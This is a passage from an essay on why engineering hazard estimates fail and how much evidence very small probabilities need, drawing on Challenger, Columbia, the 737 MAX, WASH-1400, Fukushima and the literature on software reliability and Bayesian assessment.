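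The engineers' figure was much closer to the record of earlier rockets. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. The shuttle's two boosters would double the risk. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Carrying a crew made safety more important, but it wasn't evidence that the shuttle was safe.

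In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Harry Jones describes how low failure estimates got into NASA's official studies. NASA needed a risk estimate because a shuttle was due to launch a spacecraft containing plutonium. Past launches suggested that boosters failed about once in 40 flights, but NASA "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force objected that this had "no quantitative justification at all". NASA's Johnson Space Center then did its own analysis and estimated a 1 in 100,000 chance of the kind of booster failure that later destroyed Challenger.

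NASA also misread the damage to the O-rings. Hot gas had eroded them on some earlier flights, in one case by a third of their radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only after it was cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing. NASA's mathematical model of the erosion was a curve fitted to scattered data on a similar material. Some of the data points were twice the value on the curve, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising.

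The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. The forecast was about −1°C, and the coldest previous launch had been at about 12°C. The engineers could not prove that the cold was dangerous, partly because the discussion focused on flights with damaged O-rings, and those flights had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission later looked at the flights without O-ring damage as well. All four of the coolest launches had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coolest launches would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300.

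Jones recounts that the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had followed the rules when they approved the launch. She had expected to find that they had broken the rules to launch on time, as many people believed. Each time a shuttle returned safely with eroded rings, participants in the formal review treated the damage as a little more normal. If Vaughan is right, replacing the managers with more honest ones would not have prevented the accident, because they would have followed the same procedure and approved the launch.

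Even the engineers seem to have been too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest risk model to estimate the risk at earlier points in the programme. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reproduces the result for the first flight, a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew. A newspaper report quoted on the forum collectSPACE gives slightly different figures of 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen. These estimates may be somewhat high, because the model's builders knew about both shuttle accidents. If the risk was 1 in 10 on each flight, NASA had only an 8% chance of safely completing the 24 flights before Challenger. Over the whole programme, it lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

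Hamlin found that the risk barely fell during the shuttle's first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with the main causes. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that even a detailed risk analysis just before Challenger would have put the risk at about a fifth of its true level. Without the managers' optimism, then, the estimate would have been much closer to the truth but still too low.

### Columbia and the Crater model

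On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Cameras recorded the strike, and engineers had about two weeks to judge the damage before the shuttle returned. They used Crater, an equation that estimates how deeply debris will penetrate a shuttle's heat-shield tiles. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's August 2003 report, tests had validated Crater for debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The engineers estimated that the foam was 400 times as large, at 1,200 cubic inches.

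Crater predicted that the foam could have penetrated deeper than the thickness of the tiles. The engineers discounted this because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests and did not allow for the denser layer at the bottom of each tile. But those tests had used tiny pieces, so the engineers were extrapolating both when they ran the model and when they assumed it would still overestimate the damage.

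The front edge of the wing was made of a different material, reinforced carbon, and needed a separate calculation. The available tests had used ice, which would break through if it struck at more than 15 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that foam would not break through at angles of up to 21 degrees. Some of them were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analysed the front edge further, where the foam had hit. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. That July, investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a real wing panel and made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

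Engineers had asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. They might have mattered, because the board thought a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible. According to Benjamin and colleagues, debris strikes had already become much more common after NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam in the late 1990s. The change unexpectedly caused the increase and raised the estimated risk of losing a crew by about 80%. After the accident, NASA wrote a standard for judging how far to trust a model's results.

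### Pilots' reactions in the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so one faulty sensor could activate it at the wrong moment. Boeing classified this failure in normal flight as "major", two categories below "catastrophic". Under US guidance, a major failure should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. The guidance also says no single fault should be able to cause a catastrophic failure, so Boeing could not have relied on one sensor if it had classified the failure as catastrophic.

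The classification assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but the National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the tests simulated only the tail movement, not the sensor failure that would cause it. In a real aircraft, that failure also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and triggers messages that the speed and altitude readings disagree. Pilots have to work out which of these problems is real while the software keeps pushing the nose down.

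A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines one in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The day before the first crash, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. That flight was a near miss, although the safe landing appeared to support Boeing's assumption that pilots could cope.

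Boeing had evidence against the assumption before the aircraft entered service. According to a 2020 report by the House Transportation Committee, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. After the Lion Air crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

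Indonesia's investigators noted that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines. A reviewer who checked the assessment only against those guidelines would have passed it. An AI that learned to write hazard assessments from existing ones could easily repeat the same assumptions.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In the 1950s, General Electric tried to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster and gave up. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that the company's staff struggled to imagine all the ways a reactor could fail. The statisticians and engineers didn't understand each other's fields. The first full calculation was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

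The team used two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. Analysts use past records to estimate how likely each component is to fail, then combine these estimates into a probability for the whole accident, even if no such accident has ever been seen.

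The team estimated that a reactor's fuel would overheat and melt, known as a core melt, once in every 20,000 years of operation. With 100 reactors, that is a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The team thought its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. It accepted that nobody could prove its list of accidents was complete, but thought it was unlikely to have missed one that would significantly change the total.

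Engineering hazard estimates can be too low when they assume that failures are independent. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if one in twenty of a pump's failures has a cause that also disables the other pump, such as a flood or a maintenance mistake, both will fail about six times in 10,000. An analyst who leaves out the shared causes will underestimate the risk by a factor of about six, even if the analyst knows each pump's failure rate exactly.

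In 1977 the Commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed the method but could not tell whether its risk estimate was too high or too low. They were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated" because of poor data, weak statistics and the difficulty of quantifying failures with shared causes. They also doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. Some errors made the risk look too high, because the study did not account for operators' ability to improvise in an emergency. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis repeated that the study had understated the uncertainty but not necessarily the risk.

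The study was also so hard to follow that outsiders struggled to check it. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission summary, the reviewers complained that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some good criticisms. The Commission then announced that it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable, in a statement quoted by the campaign group WISE International. The nuclear industry's consultants, Science Applications, Inc., took a different view in their *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*. They concluded that the core-melt estimate was probably 12 times too high, but agreed that the error bars were much too narrow.

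Lewis and colleagues also pointed out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research and regulation gave too little priority to one of WASH-1400's most useful findings, that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error were important sources of risk. Six months later, in March 1979, a routine disturbance at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to a small leak through a stuck valve. The operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

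Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents with core melts, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate estimated in WASH-1400 but within its stated range. Counting each melted reactor at Fukushima separately raises the total to five and the rate to one per 3,000, which is outside the range. The comparison is rough because WASH-1400 covered American water-cooled reactors and Chernobyl's design was very different.

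Three accidents are also too few to measure the rate well. Even if the true rate were one per 20,000 reactor-years, there would be about a 4% chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. The causes of the accidents are more informative than their number. Benjamin and colleagues argue that only Fukushima came from a kind of risk that analysts had recognised. WASH-1400 left out the poor control-room instruments that misled the operators at Three Mile Island, and risk analyses of the time did not cover the kind of dangerous actions that operators took at Chernobyl.

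### Tsunami heights at Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) originally designed the Fukushima Daiichi plant for a tsunami 3.122 metres high, the height the 1960 Chilean tsunami had reached nearby. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) regards stating the height to the millimetre as a sign of false confidence. The site was a natural bluff about 30 metres high, but TEPCO cut it down to 10 metres, partly to make it easier to bring in equipment and pump up seawater.

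In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants. It divided the sea off eastern Japan into eight zones and assigned each a maximum earthquake based on a past event. For Fukushima, TEPCO used earthquakes of about magnitude 7.5 and calculated a tsunami height of 5.7 metres. The method relied on the false assumption that the largest known earthquake in a zone was close to the largest possible. The seismologist Masataka Ando had argued decades earlier that earthquakes along the same undersea trench vary in size, so the last big one need not be the maximum.

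In 2008, TEPCO tried a different assumption, based on a government research body's conclusion that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along that part of the trench. When TEPCO's engineers modelled one off Fukushima, the tsunami was 8.4 to 10.2 metres high. Japan's official investigation committee later reported that in the same calculation the water reached 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. A separate calculation, based on research into a tsunami in 869, gave 8.7 to 9.2 metres. TEPCO set both calculations aside, saying that the first had no agreed model of the source and the second needed a search for tsunami deposits in the ground.

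In November 2010 TEPCO told an international symposium that it had "assessed and confirmed the safety" of its plants. Its estimate of the maximum water level was still 5.7 metres, now made up of a 4.4-metre tsunami and 1.3 metres of tide. According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu, the analysis also seems to have wrongly treated the tsunami like water rising in a bath, when a long wave that meets a vertical wall can climb to more than twice its original height. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent waves about 13 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi plant. They disabled 12 of the 13 emergency generators, many of which were in basements, and the fuel melted in three reactors.

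The tsunami that struck the Fukushima plant had a precedent. A catalogue of Pacific tsunamis published in 1974 listed the one in 869 as among Japan's most intense and cited 19 earlier studies of it. Yet *Fukushima, risk, and probability* (Perrow, 2011) quotes a former director of the plant as saying that "there was no precedent" for such a tsunami.

It is harder to say whether the 2008 results were strong enough to require action. A Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in 2022, but a higher court overturned the decision in 2025, ruling that they could not have foreseen the tsunami. The US National Research Council thought that moving the generators and other electrical equipment higher might not have saved the plant. Synolakis and Kânoğlu disagree, arguing that generators six metres higher would probably have survived and that moving them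 would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Whether TEPCO should have moved the generators depended only partly on whether it could have foreseen the tsunami. Moving them would have cost so little compared with the harm it might prevent that even a small probability of flooding justified it, whether or not TEPCO trusted its 2008 tsunami estimates.

### Can one earthquake refute a hazard map?

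The 2011 earthquake also started a dispute about the maps that governments use to set building standards. For each place, these maps usually show a level of shaking that earthquakes have a stated probability of exceeding, such as 10% in 50 years. In *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (2012), Seth Stein, Robert Geller and Mian Liu pointed out that recent disasters in Japan, China and Haiti had struck places that the maps showed as relatively safe. They wanted scientists to test the maps against later events and compare them with simple alternatives, such as a map that shows the same hazard everywhere.

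Thomas Hanks, Gregory Beroza and Shinji Toda replied that a single earthquake cannot refute a probability. If a map gives each of many places a 10% chance of stronger shaking, it should occur at about a tenth of them. People who look only at that tenth will always think the map has failed.

One episode of strong shaking is weak evidence against a hazard map that gave it a 10% chance. If the true chance was 30%, the shaking was three times as likely as the map implied, so observing it only triples the odds against the map. A single event can be much stronger evidence against a very small probability. If NASA's managers were right about the shuttle, the chance of losing one in the first 25 flights was about 1 in 4,000. If the engineers were right, it was 22%, nearly 900 times as high, so one accident was almost enough to settle the disagreement.

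Stein, Geller and Liu are right that the maps need testing, and some have since been tested. In 2016, Edward Brooks, Stein and Bruce Spencer compared Japan's maps with a 510-year record of shaking. The official maps did worse than uniform maps, and even randomly shuffled ones, by the maps' own standard, which is the share of places where shaking exceeded the predicted level. But they did better at predicting how strong the shaking would be at each place. So the maps had some discrimination, because they contained information about where the danger was, but poor calibration, because their probabilities were unreliable.

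These results don't establish how well the maps will predict future earthquakes, because the mapmakers already knew about many of the past ones. But they show that a forecaster can't dismiss every failure as bad luck. If a probability is too small, or the period it covers too long, for any realistic record to provide evidence against it, users need some other reason to believe it.

### Four kinds of failure

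The five cases involve four kinds of failure, and most of them involve several at once.

| Case | Wrong assumption | Extrapolation | Causes left out | Warning not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | A rocket with a crew must be far safer than other rockets | Launch about 13°C colder than any before | Little allowance for risks not yet understood | Engineers advised waiting for warmer weather |
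| Columbia | Crater would still overestimate the damage | Foam 400 times larger than the test pieces | No full analysis of the wing's front edge | Engineers asked for photographs |
| 737 MAX | Pilots would respond in about four seconds | Simulator results applied to a more confusing emergency | Other alarms from the same faulty sensor | A test pilot took over ten seconds |
| WASH-1400 | Error bounds of a factor of five were wide enough | Failure data from other settings applied to reactors | Misleading instruments, some operator errors | Reviewers pointed to small leaks and human error |
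| Fukushima | Earthquakes near the plant would be about magnitude 7.5 | A short record used to set the maximum | Waves climbing when they hit land | TEPCO's own 2008 calculation |

Extrapolation is the easiest of these failures to detect. It requires only a record of the conditions in which the model was tested, to compare with the new case. The engineers who used Crater knew that the foam was much too large for the tested range, so the check worked. But they had no better model ready, and nobody had decided in advance what to do when a case fell outside the range.

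A reviewer can look for wrong assumptions by changing each one and seeing how much the result changes. When TEPCO raised the assumed earthquake magnitude from 7.5 to 8.2, its estimate of the tsunami's height rose from 5.7 metres to at least 8.4. When a Boeing pilot took ten seconds to respond instead of four, a "major" failure became a catastrophic one. If a plausible change reverses the decision, the assumption needs better evidence or the design needs more margin. AI could make this much easier by repeating an analysis under hundreds of assumptions, although somebody still has to decide which ones are plausible.

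Causes that the analyst left out are harder to find, because there is no number for the analyst to vary. Lewis and colleagues thought that no fault tree could be complete, even in principle. The analyst can only try to show that the missing causes add little risk. Near misses can reveal causes that nobody had thought of. The eroded O-rings, the falling foam and the Lion Air flight on the day before the crash were signs that the analysis was missing something, but people took the safe landings as reassurance. The next section gives a formula for including the chance that the analysis itself is flawed.

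Unlike the others, the last kind of failure would have happened even with a more accurate forecast. In every case in the table, somebody had raised a relevant concern before the accident. The organizations lacked what banks call effective challenge, because the people with doubts did not have the power to stop the launch, ground the aircraft or move the generators. They usually had to prove that the system was dangerous, when the people in charge should have had to show that it was safe.

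### Estimates that held up

These cases cannot show how often hazard estimates are wrong, because they became famous when the estimates failed, and estimates that hold up don't prompt inquiries. Similarly, an investigator who searches a large organisation's records after a disaster will probably find that an engineer had raised concerns, but may not know how many similar concerns came to nothing. Jones thinks the inquiries into both shuttle accidents suffered from this kind of hindsight and made the causes look more obvious than they had been.

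The estimate for Onagawa, another nuclear plant on the same coast as Fukushima Daiichi, held up. In 1968 the plant's owner, Tohoku Electric, first estimated a likely maximum tsunami of only about 3 metres, based on events in 1896 and 1933. But its committee also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611. It didn't know how high they had been at the site, so it decided to build at 14.8 metres to be safe. In 2002 the company applied the civil engineers' method, which TEPCO also used, assuming much larger earthquakes, and got 13.6 metres.

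The 2011 waves were also about 13 metres high at Onagawa. The earthquake had lowered the ground there by a metre, so the plant had less than a metre to spare. Some water got into a basement through a pipe, but the reactors shut down safely. Onagawa's engineers were somewhat lucky, but unlike TEPCO, they had also left room for error.

Some estimates are too pessimistic. Jones describes a NASA analysis that gave the Apollo programme less than a 5% chance of success. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm", and the agency stopped producing them. Astronauts then landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts. The estimate may have been wrong, but Jones argues that awareness of the danger also made people work much harder to reduce it. A forecast that leads to good precautions can look wrong afterwards. The estimate's apparent failure helped persuade NASA that it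 didn't need risk analysis for the shuttle.

An estimate can also go uncontradicted because it has barely been tested. Feynman made a rough estimate of the risk from the shuttle's main engines, which had run for about 250,000 seconds with about 16 serious failures, only three of them in the second half of that time. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, which is how long one engine would run over 500 missions, so he put the risk at about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Managers had claimed 1 in 100,000. NASA never lost a shuttle to a main engine failure in 135 flights, but that doesn't show who was right, because even if the risk of such a loss had been 1 in 500 per flight, there was a 76% chance of seeing none.

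Evidence on whole programmes is less affected by the choice of famous disasters. Benjamin and colleagues examined the failure records of several rocket families and compared the total risk at the start of each programme with the part from known causes. The total was about ten times the known part for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed in a great hurry, and about three times for the American Atlas. The two were about equal for Delta, which used improved versions of parts from an earlier rocket.

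This suggests that an analyst should add a large margin for a new design built under pressure, and can add much less for one with a long record. The exact multipliers are less reliable because they come from a few programmes, mostly in spaceflight. For these rockets, the researchers had no forecasts made before the first launch and inferred the known risk from later failure rates.

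## How much evidence does a very small probability need?

Suppose an analysis gives a dam a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year. At that rate, the dam has a 99.5% chance of lasting the next 50 years without failing, compared with 95% if the true risk is ten times as high. Fifty years without a failure would be almost no evidence for the lower figure over the higher one, and few organisations can wait even that long.

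### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of failure in one trial, which could be a year of operation or a single surgical procedure. If p stays the same and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at the usual 95% level, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

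For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended to surgeons for any n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a particular complication can rule out a risk above 3%, but not a risk of 2%. For the dam, n has to be 3/0.0001, or 30,000 failure-free years. Observing 300 dams for a century would be enough, but only if they were similar enough to share one failure rate. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 years.

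The 3/n figure is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. Drug regulators call for the rule when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make a side effect look more common than it is. Adding several limits together exaggerates the risk further, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If ten components each pass 1,000 tests, the rule limits each failure rate to 0.3%, and adding the limits gives 3% for the whole machine. But if the ten rates added up to 3%, the tests should have produced about 30 failures. Because there were none, the results support a limit of 0.3% for all ten together.

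For this reason, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that it is better to be "candid than conservative" and to use everything already known about the risk.

### Testing software for very rare failures

Aircraft software made the problem urgent because critical systems in civil aircraft are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is not excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

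In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA's Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software that should fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. Such software would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for a failure to 114 years.

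Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the rate at which six experimental programs improved as programmers fixed their bugs. Even if each trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so progress slows. In a command-and-control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

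Testing is more practical for a system that acts rarely but runs quickly, as many forecasting models do. If a program makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million years shrink to about 16 months. However, the tester also has to know the right answer to each test, and hardly any right answers exist for forecasts of rare disasters.

Littlewood and Strigini used a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that nobody had a way to validate such extreme reliability in complex software. If an observer has no useful prior information, software that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. A good development method doesn't help much either, because few methods have a long enough record. Again assuming no useful prior information, a method that has succeeded n times out of n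 has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again. After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will fall short.

Littlewood and Strigini still held this view in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt was then whether the simulation was realistic and the program marking the answers was correct. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They also disliked others using their argument to defend certifying systems without numerical evidence. An organisation that can't show that a system meets its target can openly accept a weaker target, use the system with limited confidence, or not use it.

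### Combining test results with prior evidence

Engineers usually know things about a system beyond its test record, such as how they designed it and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the test results. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. But when the tests produce few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and that shape is hard to justify.

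In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as being 90% confident that a design meets its safety goal. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the assessor uses whichever gives the least favourable answer.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would need 275 million fatality-free miles to show that it was at least as safe. Now suppose an assessor is already 90% confident that the car meets a goal of being 100 times safer. The least favourable prior is then that the car either only just meets the goal or is very slightly worse than a human driver, with odds of 9 to 1. After n fatality-free miles, the odds have grown by a factor of about

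e^(n(h − g)),

where h is the human fatality rate and g is the goal. To be 95% confident, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1, so the factor only has to reach 19/9, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who is just 10% confident at the start needs a factor of 171 and 476 million miles.

Most of the reduction in required driving therefore comes from the initial confidence, which somebody has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, and on how often similar systems turned out to be safe. Even then, no amount of fatality-free driving can support a claim stricter than the original goal unless the assessor has further evidence.

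The test miles also count for less when conditions change. Suppose the car has driven the 69 million miles in one city and the company wants to move it to another. The car needs another 19 million miles there if the assessor is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous, and about 170 million if the assessor is only 80% confident.

More cautious assumptions can require far more evidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers the evidence needed for a 99% probability that software would handle its next 46 tasks correctly. A prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely requires 4,602 failure-free trials. If the assessor commits to only part of that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, the number can rise to 46,861.

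All these calculations treat the trials as independent, but a car may meet the same easy conditions for months. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, let the assessor doubt that the trials are independent. In the worst case, confidence at first rises with each success but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures may only mean that conditions stayed easy. They also found that records which count failures without separating false alarms from misses can make even a cautious assessor too confident. Anyone who keeps forecast records should therefore log false alarms and misses separately, along with the conditions at the time.

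### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk analysis gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the analysis is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the analysis is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1 in 100. Then

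P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or 11 in a million. About ten of the eleven come from the possibility of a flaw. If the analysts refined their work until their own figure was one in a billion, the total would still be about 10 in a million. But if the report had put the risk at 10%, the same doubts would have made almost no difference.

The chance that an analysis is flawed is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors should be higher. Another study found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, although most were rounding or copying errors.

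The flaw can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program produced figures in imperial units and another processed them as metric.

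Ord and colleagues' main example is the safety of particle colliders. One study estimated a chance of less than 2 in a billion per year that a collider at Brookhaven in New York would create a kind of matter that could consume the Earth. The study's argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk.

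The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument for its safety. The argument relied partly on the fact that the Earth had survived so far, but even in a universe where planets were often destroyed, anyone able to ask the question would be living on a planet that had survived. When they corrected for this, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, so the collider was apparently still safe.

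### Are the added numbers just guesses?

The formula uses two numbers that nobody can measure. The table shows how the total changes with them for a reported risk of 1 in a million.

| Chance that the analysis is flawed | Total if a flaw means a risk of 1 in 10,000 | Total if it means 1 in 100 | Total if it means 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.01 in a million | 2 in a million | 11 in a million |
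| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 in a million | 11 in a million | 101 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 2 in a million | 101 in a million | 1,001 in a million |

Because the range is thousandfold, nobody should quote "11 in a million" as a measurement. But people who use the reported figure unchanged are also guessing, because they assume that a flaw would add no risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay comparing AI risk with the Challenger disaster, argues that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice with consequences.

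The base rate for similar systems is a sensible starting value for P(X|not A), because a worthless analysis leaves the reader knowing no more than they did without it. Boosters before the shuttle had failed about once in 40 flights, so even a 10% chance that NASA's 1 in 100,000 estimate was flawed would have raised the risk to about 1 in 400. For a well-understood type of dam with a low base rate, the same doubt would add much less. A new technology has no base rate, so P(X|not A) has to be guessed.

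The formula can also be used in reverse to find how confident someone would have to be for a small figure to be believable. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from a disaster that would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought such a low figure needed its own argument, and that nobody had made one.

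Some physicists have claimed much more certainty. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study for the collider, spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure may follow correctly from the theory, but nobody can be that sure they haven't made a mistake.

Another objection is that extra uncertainty could just as easily lower the risk estimate. That is true of a moderate estimate, but almost any other value is higher than one in a billion. A third objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. This answers the pencil example but doesn't settle how plausible a mechanism has to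 be before it counts.

### What shared errors do to a second check

An independent check is the obvious way to make a flaw less likely. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the errors in an analysis. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If their misses have a correlation of r, the proportion that both miss is

0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9.

If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, then 5.5% of errors get past both reviewers. The second reviewer catches only 45% of the errors that the first one missed, instead of the 90% expected if their misses were independent.

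The same thing happens with backup equipment, like the reactor's two emergency pumps, and the effect is larger when each part is very reliable. If each pump fails once in 1,000 attempts, a correlation of 0.1 between their failures makes joint failures a hundred times as common as they would be if the pumps failed independently.

Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never talk to each other. Suppose 90% of errors are easy to spot and each of two reviewers misses 3% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each reviewer misses 73% of them. Each reviewer misses 10% of all errors, but both miss the same 5.4%. Littlewood and Strigini give this variation in difficulty as one reason separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

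John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs to test whether they would fail independently. The versions failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together much more often than independent versions would have. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report clear evidence that using several versions improves reliability, but no agreement on how much.

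Testing can't establish that very rare failures are independent either. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead failed together once in 10 million hours, the system would be a thousand times less safe than claimed, yet a 100-year test would probably reveal no joint failures.

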